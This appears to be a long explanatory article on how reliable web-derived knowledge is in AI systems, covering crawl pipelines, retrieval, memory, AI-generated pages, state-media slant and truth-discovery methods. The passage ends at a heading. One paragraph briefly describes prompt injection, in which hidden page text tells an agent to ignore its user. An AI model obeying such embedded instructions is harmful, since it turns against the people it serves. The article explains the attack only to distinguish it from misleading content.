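# How reliable is the knowledge that AI systems gather from the web on their own?

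## How AI systems take knowledge from the web

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that have learned to predict text. Most of what these chatbots can state about the world comes from web pages. Other programs fetch the pages and extract their text automatically, which is usually called scraping or crawling. People check very few of the pages because there are too many.

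Web text reaches an AI system by three routes. In pretraining, the main training stage, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it scraped from the web. In retrieval, a program fetches pages when the system receives a question and adds their text to the model's input. With persistent memory, the system writes and stores text or records, then reuses them in later sessions. The route determines how long a false claim lasts, who can correct it, and whether anyone can still trace its source.

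Suppose Harrowmere Bridge opened in 1931, but the local tourist office's website gives 1913 because somebody accidentally swapped two digits. The rest of the page is accurate.

### Two links that can break

Whether a system gets the date right depends on two links. The page-to-world link holds when the page's content is true, and the system-to-page link holds when what the system stores or repeats matches that content. The tourist office's mistake breaks the page-to-world link. If the page had given 1931 and the system had picked up the date of a later repair, the system-to-page link would have broken instead. Someone who reads only the final answer cannot tell which link broke.

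Researchers at Google needed this distinction when they tried to fill a database with facts from the web. Their paper, *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), works through an example in which five programs extract Barack Obama's nationality from eight web pages. Four pages give the USA, two give Kenya and two give no nationality. The programs return twelve readings of each country, so a simple count ends in a tie. However, five of the twelve Kenya readings come from programs that misread a page. One of the USA readings is also a mistake, because the program extracted the correct answer from a page that gives Kenya.

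Two errors can cancel out if a system misreads a false claim and ends up with a true one. Suppose a page's claim is true with probability *a*, the system reproduces it correctly with probability *f*, and a misreading happens to produce a true claim with probability *b*. If misreadings are equally common on true and false pages, then precision, the share of stored or stated claims that are correct, is *fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*. With *a* at 0.95, *f* at 0.90 and *b* close to zero, as it would be for dates, precision is about 0.855.

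Whether errors come more often from the web pages or from the software that reads them depends on the system. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion*, drew 25 false records at random from a collection of 1.6 billion. Only one (4%) came from a page that was itself wrong. The rest were software errors, such as confusing the Broadway show *Les Misérables* with the novel. The sample is tiny, and only about 30% of what the extraction programs of 2013 collected was correct. Language models read much better than those programs, so the pages themselves presumably account for a larger share of today's errors.

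### From web page to clean text

Most published accounts of training data begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for nearly every step after that.

The first step is to turn a page's code into plain text, and this loses some of the content. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three common extraction programs on the same archived pages and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one program, only 39% passed with more than one. Tables are damaged most. One program generally drops them, another can lose the contents of cells, and the third sometimes merges columns. If the tourist office had put its opening dates in a table, they could be lost or garbled before the text reached any model.

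Publication dates tend to disappear at this point too. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four widely used ones and lists none of the four as extracting metadata such as the publication date. Without a date, a statement that was true in 2015 looks the same as one that is true now.

Developers then filter the documents they have collected. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents and discarded spam, text full of symbols, text in languages other than English, and documents of extreme length or from blocklisted sites, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, after removing only exact copies. Some of the copies are the same page fetched again in a later year, so the figures do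 not measure how much websites copy from one another.

The Olmo 3 team kept only the document with the latest crawl date from each group of almost identical documents, which affects whether corrections survive. If the tourist office corrects its page and the crawler returns, the corrected version replaces the old one. But if a travel site has copied the old text and the crawler reaches that copy last, the copy with 1913 in it can displace the corrected original.

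Finally, a small classifier scores each page for quality. The Olmo 3 team trained it to favour text that resembles chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations over ordinary web text, so the score measures similarity to those kinds of writing. None of the steps compares a claim with anything outside the page, so a page that gives a date as 1913 passes as easily as one that gives it as 1931. Newer models use much the same process. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes it for pages archived up to October 2025.

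Commercial developers also crawl the web themselves, using separate robots for different purposes. OpenAI runs GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot for its search features and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic has ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Site owners can use robots.txt, a file of rules for crawlers, to allow some robots and block others, although OpenAI warns that the rules may not apply to visits triggered by a user. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single fetch for both training and search.

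### Pretraining

During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to continuations of a piece of text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual continuation more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the *Olmo 3* mix, web pages supply 76% of the tokens, and the separately prepared copy of Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplies 0.04%.

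Training on the tourist office's page makes the model slightly more likely to write "1913" after the name of the bridge, and pages with the right date do the same for "1931". The weights don't record which page caused which change, so the source is lost. A researcher with access to the training text could search it for the date, but for most commercial models only the developer has that access.

The error lasts as long as the model stays in use, and it can last longer because the old snapshot remains in the archive, where the next model's developers can collect it. Correcting the website or blocking the crawler does not change a model that has already trained on the page. Anthropic says that blocking ClaudeBot signals that a site's future material should be left out of training data. Only the developer can correct the model, either by retraining it or through post-training, the later stage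 that shapes how it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers know about those errors, but they are unlikely to know about a wrong opening date for a minor bridge.

### Retrieval

Retrieval adds a page's text to the model's input without changing the model's weights. In the simplest version, a search engine returns a few pages and the model answers from them. A search agent is a language model that chooses its own searches, reads the results and writes an answer or report. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop. At each step the agent plans, searches, reads, analyses or synthesises, and adds the outcome to a running record, from which it writes the final report. The source of a claim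 can be dropped along the way, so that "1913, according to the tourist office" becomes "1913".

A single page has far more influence when a system searches the web to answer a question. In pretraining it is one document among billions, but here it may be one of ten search results, or the only one that mentions the bridge. The error is also easier to fix. Once the tourist office corrects its page and any stored copy in the search index is updated, the system will give 1931 the next time someone asks, without any work by its developer. Because the system has the page's address when it reads the page, it can show the user where the date came from. But answers that people have already received, and perhaps pasted into their own documents, stay wrong.

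### Persistent memory

*From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, defines this memory as a store outside the model that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The survey distinguishes three stages of development. In the simplest, the system keeps a log of what it observed and did. In "reflection", it reviews a log and writes a refined note. In "experience", it condenses many logs into general rules. Rewriting stored records into shorter or more general notes is called consolidation. It makes claims harder to trace because, as Luo and colleagues describe it, the refined note becomes an independent entry, detached from the log behind it.

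ChatGPT stores some notes unchanged and rewrites others. The unchanged notes, called saved memories, date from 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement, acknowledges that they "go stale over time and eventually become incorrect or irrelevant". The newer system works in the background, drawing on many conversations to keep a current picture of the user. When this works, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Each rewrite can also cause drift, in which what the system has stored moves further from the truth or from what its sources said.

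Suppose a user is writing a guide to Harrowmere Bridge, and ChatGPT reads the tourist office's page and saves a note of the 1913 date as background to the project. The error lasts until somebody removes it or a later update overwrites it. If the tourist office corrects its website, the correction does not reach the note unless the system fetches the page again. The user can correct the note if they notice the error. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it. It also says that a list of sources, such as past chats, saved memories and files, may appear under an answer, but that the list may not show everything that shaped the response. At best, the list leads the user back to the conversation, and from there perhaps to the web page.

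Luo and colleagues add that outdated knowledge often fails without visible signs. Many memory systems look up notes by similarity of meaning, so an obsolete note about the bridge matches a question about the bridge as well as a current note does.

A memory can be built to avoid much of this. Knowledge bases, the older example, store facts as separate machine-readable records. *Machine Knowledge* (Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues, 2021) describes a record of Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds that includes the years 1965 to 1977, and explains that a record can also include where the fact came from. The Google collection of 1.6 billion records kept the web address, the extraction program and the surrounding context for every entry. With records like these, an operator who learns that the tourist office was wrong can find everything that came from its page.

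### Hallucination, prompt injection and citation support

The wrong date has a source, so it is not a hallucination in the sense of a claim with no source. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this distinction with a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training text ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo, though Paris has since hosted the Games. *HalluLens* does not count this false answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the text the model learned from. It does count answers that contradict a document in the model's input, which it calls "intrinsic" hallucinations. In those cases, the link between system and page fails.

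Kalai and colleagues proved that standard pretraining causes language models to hallucinate even when every sentence in the training text is true. Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If this classifier often mistakes false statements for valid ones, or the reverse, the model must also generate falsehoods, at a rate of roughly twice the classifier's error rate or more. The result is simpler for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers models that have only been pretrained and assumes they are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The bound does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't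 know", since it makes no errors.

The opening date of an obscure bridge is a fact of this kind. Even if every page about Harrowmere gave the correct date, a model might answer 1927, a year that appears on none of them. To a user, 1927 and 1913 would both look like mistakes. Telling them apart requires knowing what was in the training text. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that researchers generally have not established this for popular question sets such as TriviaQA and SimpleQA. A low score on such a set therefore shows that a model is often wrong, but not whether bad pages are to blame.

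Prompt injection is a separate problem, in which a page contains instructions addressed to the machine, such as hidden text that tells an agent to ignore its user. A misleading page only presents something false as fact. Zhu and colleagues built their tests on this difference, using documents that support a false conclusion without interfering with the agent's instructions. A defence that looks for embedded instructions would find none on the tourist office's page.

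Citation support measures whether a cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. If the tourist office's page wrongly gives 1913, an answer that repeats that date and cites the page has perfect citation support, while an answer that cites the same page for the correct date, 1931, has none. Zhu and colleagues count a false claim as adopted only when the report endorses it as its own conclusion, so quoting the 1913 date to reject it does not count.

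### Kinds of evidence

Researchers study the two links in several ways, each of which covers only part of the chain. They measure scraped text to learn what the pages are like, including how many are copied or machine-generated, but these measurements don't show what a system absorbs. They also use mathematical models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, for instance how little ten agreeing pages prove when nine copied the tenth, but the real web may not meet those assumptions.

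Experiments can establish cause. When researchers train two models on text that differs only in some planted falsehoods, any consistent difference in the models' answers comes from the falsehoods, although these models are often smaller than commercial ones. Laboratory tests of search agents similarly control what the agent retrieves. They measure how often an agent adopts a false claim from a page it is given, but not how often a search would return such a page. Planting a claim on the live web tests real search engines too, but these experiments cover few claims, usually on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about.

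Audits ask public products questions and count the wrong answers. They come closest to what users experience, but they rarely show which step caused an error, and the products change from month to month. Systems that built knowledge bases from the web over several years provide a long record of their precision, but they used older technology. Memory experiments track an agent's notes through repeated rewriting, mostly on artificial tasks. Tests of learned knowledge try to measure what a model has learned and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. These tests need a reference list of correct answers, which can itself contain errors. If its compiler took the bridge's date from the tourist office, a model that correctly answers 1931 is marked wrong.

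## What measurements of the web show about scraped text

Researchers can study scraped text without testing any AI system. They sample Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, a digital library that keeps dated copies of websites, or search a published training collection. These studies can show how the text differs from the world it describes, but an AI system may not learn the errors they find, because a filter may remove a false page or accurate pages may outweigh it.

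### Extraction errors

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique, but the phrase appears in published papers, and language models repeat it. ZME Science traces it to a 1950s paper in *Bacteriological Reviews*. One page of the paper had "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" in the next, and the software that digitised it read straight across both columns and joined the words.

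The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reappeared in 2017 and 2019, this time probably because of a translation error. The new papers came from Iran, and the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot in Persian script, according to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* counted nearly two dozen articles with the phrase on Google Scholar. A Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research had spotted it in a paper that the journal has since retracted. Odd phrases like this can be a sign of a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated papers, but the publisher Elsevier defended this one.

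Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested whether language models had learned the nonsense phrase by giving them passages from the old papers to continue. GPT-3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 supplied the phrase, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. After comparing what developers had disclosed about each model's training text, they judged Common Crawl the most likely source.

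At first the printed page was correct and only the system's reading of it was wrong. Once people had used the phrase in new papers, those pages contained the error too, and even a program that read them perfectly would pick it up. It is hard to estimate from this case how common such errors are. Investigators could trace this one because hardly anyone would write the phrase by chance, whereas a misread date is hard to tell from a correct one.

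A broader measure is how much usable text a crawl yields. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 71 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. Only 58% of the 194.9 billion page captures gave at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. The other 42% does not measure lost knowledge, because much of it was pages that never held prose, such as login and navigation pages.

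### Old text and missing pages

A new snapshot of the web contains a lot of old text, and usually nothing marks it as old. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found a publication date in the code of only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample.

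In Pew's July 2026 snapshot, a program that detects AI writing flagged 10% of all pages, but 35% of the dated pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If those dated pages were typical of all pages published since the release, and the program flagged no earlier pages, about 70% of the snapshot would predate ChatGPT. Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset, so the true figure could be quite different.

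Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. *Dated Data* (2024) contrasts this with the effective cutoff, the date that best matches the model's knowledge of a particular source. It estimates the effective cutoff without access to the training text, by comparing how well a model predicts successive versions of the same documents. For a variety of models, especially newer ones, the effective cutoff differed drastically from the stated one. One cause is that new Common Crawl snapshots include old pages. Another is that duplicate removal is imperfect, so outdated versions of a document can remain alongside the current one. Keeping the copy with the latest crawl date, as the Olmo 3 team did, does not solve this, because an old text can have a recent crawl date.

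*LLMLagBench* (2025) uses time-sensitive factual questions to find the date after which a model's answers get worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, that date was September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff, which the paper gives as July 2024. When asked, the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. It declined 5.9% of questions about events before the detected date and 32.2% of questions about later events, so it still attempted about two-thirds of the questions where its knowledge was thin. The gap between the detected and declared cutoffs may be partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so any snapshot of the web contains relatively little about the months just before it was taken.

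A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) examines this because a forecasting test is worthless if the model has already read the outcome. The stated date may cover only pretraining, while user feedback collected later adds some newer information, so the actual cutoff can be up to a few months later. For a model whose weights no longer change, the release date is the only firm limit on what it learned in training, but the developer can still add newer facts to the instructions that accompany each conversation.

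Web pages also disappear. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to compile a list of 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. When they visited, 70 of the reputable sites (2%) and 38 of the misinformation sites (5%) had no working home page. These counts don't include pages missing from sites whose home pages still work.

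If Harrowmere's tourist office closed its website and search indexes dropped the page, a search agent could no longer read the 1913 date there. Old snapshots would still contain the date, and the office could no longer correct it at the source.

### Which sites let crawlers in

Reputable news sites are much more likely than misinformation sites to ask AI crawlers to stay away. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked each site's robots.txt file for rules about 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, and misinformation sites named 0.77. Archived copies of the files show that the gap was smaller in September 2023, when 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred at least one AI crawler from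 the whole site.

Popularity does not fully explain the difference between the two groups, though popular sites might have more staff to maintain these files. The groups behaved similarly among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites but diverged below that rank.

In May 2025, 52.5% of the reputable sites and 4.8% of the misinformation sites barred OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. If GPTBot obeys, the ratio of reputable to misinformation sites it can read falls by half. This estimate counts all sites equally, although a national newspaper publishes far more than a small blog. It also leaves out older snapshots, which developers can still use, and licences under which publishers sell their text to developers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine any training collection or check whether crawlers obeyed, though they cite earlier research finding that the major ones generally did.

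The rules affect retrieval as well as pretraining. By May 2025, 48% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, which gathers pages for Common Crawl, and 45% barred ChatGPT-User.

Some sites refuse a crawler's requests outright, and reputable and misinformation sites differ less in this than in their robots.txt rules. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each home page under the names of two crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, and compared the responses with those to an ordinary research crawler. They found that 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, while 18.0% and 10.2% blocked Anthropic-AI. Only about 3% of misinformation sites barred ClaudeBot in robots.txt, so the two barriers together would exclude it from at most about 29% of them. At least 42% of reputable sites exclude it through robots.txt alone. A gap remains, but it is much smaller than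 when only robots.txt is counted.

A site can also give a crawler different text from what human visitors see, a practice called cloaking. This text may be a decoy meant to mislead the crawler or waste its time. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to compare the text that the same address returns to a browser and to a crawler. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues recorded response codes and sizes, not the text itself, so they cannot tell a decoy from a real page. A similar problem affects studies based on Common Crawl, because the archive stores whatever a site gave to CCBot, including any decoys.

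### Pages written by AI

Estimates of how much web text comes from AI range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of all crawlable pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text, while Bestvater and colleagues looked only at English pages. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), sampled English pages that were new to the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), counted the mainly AI-generated articles among English articles with a publication date.

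| Source | Pages counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters, any language | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | mid-2025 | about 35% |
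| Graphite | New English articles | early 2026 | about 50% |

New pages contain more AI text than the web as a whole, which still includes many pages from before 2022. Graphite found that the AI share among new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the share among all pages has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before that. These trends may differ because the overall share can keep rising as new pages replace old ones, even if the share among new articles stays flat.

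The two estimates for English pages are harder to reconcile. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% for pages entirely in English, more than three times Pew's 10%, although both teams used Common Crawl and the Open Pangram detector.

Part of the gap comes from correcting for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a share *p* of pages contains AI text, and the detector catches a share *s* of those pages but wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. It flags *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all pages, so *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). Pew's 10% is the uncorrected *q*. Its detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, which gives *f*, and Visokay and colleagues measured an *s* of 72.5% on English test texts. These values raise Pew's figure to about 13%.

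Page length may explain more of the gap. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with under 500 characters of main text. If 42% of English captures fall below that limit and contain no AI text, their 32.8% becomes about 19% of all English pages. Differences in how the teams extracted the text and set the detector's threshold could explain the remaining gap between 19% and 13%.

AI-text detectors can do worse on real web pages than on test texts. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human writing in tests. On pages archived before 2022, when AI text was rare, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. These false alarms cluster on particular sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the company that makes Open Pangram, flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from that period, while Open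 Pangram flagged 1,593.

The main problem outside English is missed AI text. Open Pangram caught only 36% of it in the non-English tests, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that the tests did not cover. Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but they estimate from their own model that it performed close to chance on those pages. They give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026, but a range that narrow is justified only if their corrections for all these errors are right.

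Graphite reports much better accuracy for three commercial detectors, with average false positive and false negative rates below 2%. However, the AI articles in its test were unedited output from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The rise in AI text is well established, since it appears across several detectors and two archives. The exact level is uncertain, and a detector's result for a single page is weak evidence.

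AI text is least common on the sites that people tend to trust most. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it appears on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. They also estimate that it appears on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% of pages from the most prominent sites. Graphite reports that articles generated mainly by AI largely do not appear in Google and ChatGPT. If so, AI text reaches AI systems more through pretraining than through retrieval.

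A page written by AI can still be accurate. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share of AI text in 33 monthly samples and the rate of factually incorrect statements (a correlation of −0.19, with *p* = 0.27). With only 33 data points, the test could easily miss a modest effect, and it compared months, not individual AI-written and human-written pages. Most of the US adults the researchers surveyed believed that AI text was making false information more common.

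In measurements of the web, the average similarity in meaning between two AI-written pages was 33% higher than between two other pages. This raises the risk of source dependence, where several pages agree because they copy one another or share an origin. Ten AI-written pages that give the same date for Harrowmere Bridge may all reflect what one model learned from the tourist office. The growth of AI text has also revived worries about model collapse, in which models deteriorate after training on the output of earlier models.

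### Slant

A collection of pages can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, and checking the pages one by one would not reveal the problem. People write about unusual events and leave out what they take for granted, a pattern called reporting bias. A local newspaper covers the day Harrowmere Bridge closes for repairs, but not the hundreds of days when it stays open. A model that learned about the bridge only from the newspaper could describe the closure correctly and still overestimate how often the bridge closes.

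Governments can skew the text available in a whole language. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues combined a search of training text with experiments on models. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection drawn from Common Crawl, for long passages from 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches approved political content.

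About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

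To test whether commercial models had trained on state-coordinated articles, Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from those articles. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text.

To test cause and effect, researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen little Chinese, on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar events, or on random Chinese web pages. Almost 80% of the time, a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two collections had weaker effects. The original model and a copy trained on 64,000 random pages both described China as an autocracy, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a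 democracy.

Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, all translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50%, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive in Chinese.

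Chinese writers might still describe their own country more warmly without direction from the state. The Llama experiment suggests this is not the whole explanation, because scripted news shifted the model more than ordinary Chinese web text did. However, Waight and colleagues do not know how closely that experiment resembles commercial training. They also measured how favourable the answers were, not how accurate.

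The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less media freedom, models tended to give answers more favourable to the government in that language than in English. This is only a correlation, but it is what we would expect from the Chinese experiments. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been unintentional, though states could start publishing material to influence AI systems, as the pro-Russian Pravda network may already do.

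The commercial models in these tests are now old, but Messing, one of the co-authors, repeated the main tests on current models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. Tests only in English can miss this slant. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the *Nature* findings and says that NPR asked all its own questions in English.

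## What mathematical models say about agreeing, copied and recycled pages

Agreement among pages should count for more when their answers were reached independently than when they were copied from one another. Mathematical models can quantify the difference.

### When agreement is evidence

Suppose the bridge opened in either 1931 or 1913, both dates are equally likely at first, and each page is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, multiplies the odds on 1931 by 0.8/0.2, or 4, for each independent page that gives that date. Pages are independent if a mistake on one doesn't make the same mistake on another more likely. Three independent pages that agree on 1931 bring the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If two of them copied the first, they would have repeated its date whether it was right or wrong, so they add no evidence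 and the probability is 80%, the same as from the first page alone.

Suppose one page correctly gives 1931 and three others give the false date 1913, all copied from one source. A system that treats all four pages as independent puts the odds on 1931 at 4 to 64, a probability of 5.9%. If it takes the shared source into account, the odds are even and the probability is 50%, which removes the false confidence in 1913 but does not show which date is right.

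Many sites copy some facts and check others. If a page copies its date from the first page 80% of the time and otherwise looks it up independently, it will match a correct first page 96% of the time and an incorrect one 84% of the time. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the date is correct by only 0.96/0.84, or about 1.14. If two such pages agree with the first, the probability that the date is correct rises from 80% to 84%.

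Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use a general formula in which a page with accuracy *A* multiplies the odds of its answer over any other answer by *nA*/(1 − *A*), where *n* is the number of possible false answers. Two independent pages that agree on 1931 make it 94.1% likely if 1913 is the only alternative, but 99.9% likely if there are 50 equally plausible wrong years, because two careless writers would seldom pick the same wrong year. For the same reason, a vote among independent pages can work even if most of them are wrong. With 50 wrong years, each page only needs to be right more than about 2% of the time for the true year to be more likely than any particular false one.

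The formula assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, but real mistakes often aren't. Two people can independently write 1913 instead of 1931. Independent pages can also repeat the same misconception or draw on the same unreliable reference book. The 99.9% is therefore too high for many real questions.

### Estimating accuracy and truth together

Nobody knows in advance that a page is right 80% of the time, so truth discovery methods estimate the accuracy of sources and the truth of their claims together. Yin, Han and Yu (2007) presented an early method, TruthFinder, in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*. It starts by rating every website equally trustworthy, then scores each claim by how many sites make it and how trustworthy those sites are. It then sets each site's trustworthiness to the average score of its claims, and repeats these two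 steps until the scores barely change. In the researchers' tests, TruthFinder identified trustworthy sites better than popular search engines did.

This loop can reinforce a mistake if enough sites have copied it. The copied claim wins the first round, and the method then gives more weight to the sites that repeat it and less to an accurate site that disagrees. The 2009 paper *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, illustrates this with five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five. Another is right about only two, but two more sources copy from it. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Weighting the sources by accuracy makes matters worse if the method ignores copying, because the inaccurate source and one of its copiers then appear the most accurate. Without the copies, a vote gets four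 employers right, and the fifth is settled by trusting the source that was right about the other four.

To find copies, the researchers look for shared mistakes. Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time and every question has 50 possible wrong answers. If the sites are independent, they give the same wrong answer to a question 0.08% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, this rises to 16%, so a single shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 200. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, because accurate sites agree anyway. Since the mistakes are not known at first, the program estimates which answers are true, how accurate each site is and which sites copy in the same loop. It has to account for copying from the first round. Otherwise, a much-copied site's answers can be accepted as true in that round, and its errors will then count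 as shared correct answers.

*Data Fusion* tested this on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 books. The researchers checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the covers. A simple vote found the correct author list for 71% of them. Allowing for each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and allowing for both raised it to 87%. Also treating similar lists as partial agreement raised it to 89%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58%, so how often a shop was copied was a poor guide to its accuracy.

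Copy detection needs sources that overlap on many questions. Of about 385,000 pairs of bookshops, only 2,916 had at least ten books in common. Two web pages that share nothing except a date for Harrowmere Bridge provide little evidence of copying, because there are no other answers to show which page is mistaken. The basic model also considers only direct copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes harder cases, such as a site that copies from another copier, or several sites that copy from one original. The bookshop researchers reported good results on artificial data with such patterns, but the operators of a real network of sites may add variations to hide its common origin.

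Most of these methods also assume that a source is about equally accurate on everything, but a tourist office may be reliable on opening hours and careless about history. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example with two types of question on which the same people perform differently. In that example, the error rate of a simple vote falls exponentially, while the error rate of the standard accuracy-weighting method cannot. Weighting helps when its assumptions about the sources are roughly right, but it can do harm when they are wrong.

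### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to a much larger part of the web, analysing 2.8 billion records that 16 extraction programs had taken from more than two billion pages. They estimated separately whether a page made a claim and whether the claim was true, so that a website would not lose trust because a program had misread it. Separating the two questions breaks the tie over Barack Obama's nationality described earlier. Once the model discounts the unreliable programs, four pages give the USA and two give Kenya. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that the USA is correct is 99.5%.

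A site's trust score is the average probability that its claims are true, with more weight on claims the site probably did make. The method had enough records to score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. To test the scores, the researchers sampled 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and checked ten facts from each. They judged 85 trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were too trivial, such as those from a Hindi film site, which mostly gave the language of each film.

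Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Popularity evidently differs from accuracy, although the researchers checked sites with high trust scores by hand and did not measure how many accurate sites received low ones.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports methods that can check thousands of sources for copying in seconds on one server, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* concluded that doing this for billions of web sources would require more work. A false claim could therefore still gain credibility from sites that had scraped it from one another.

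A language model that reads ten search results does not explicitly carry out any of these calculations, so experiments are needed to find out how search agents respond when several false pages agree.

### What no weighting scheme can settle

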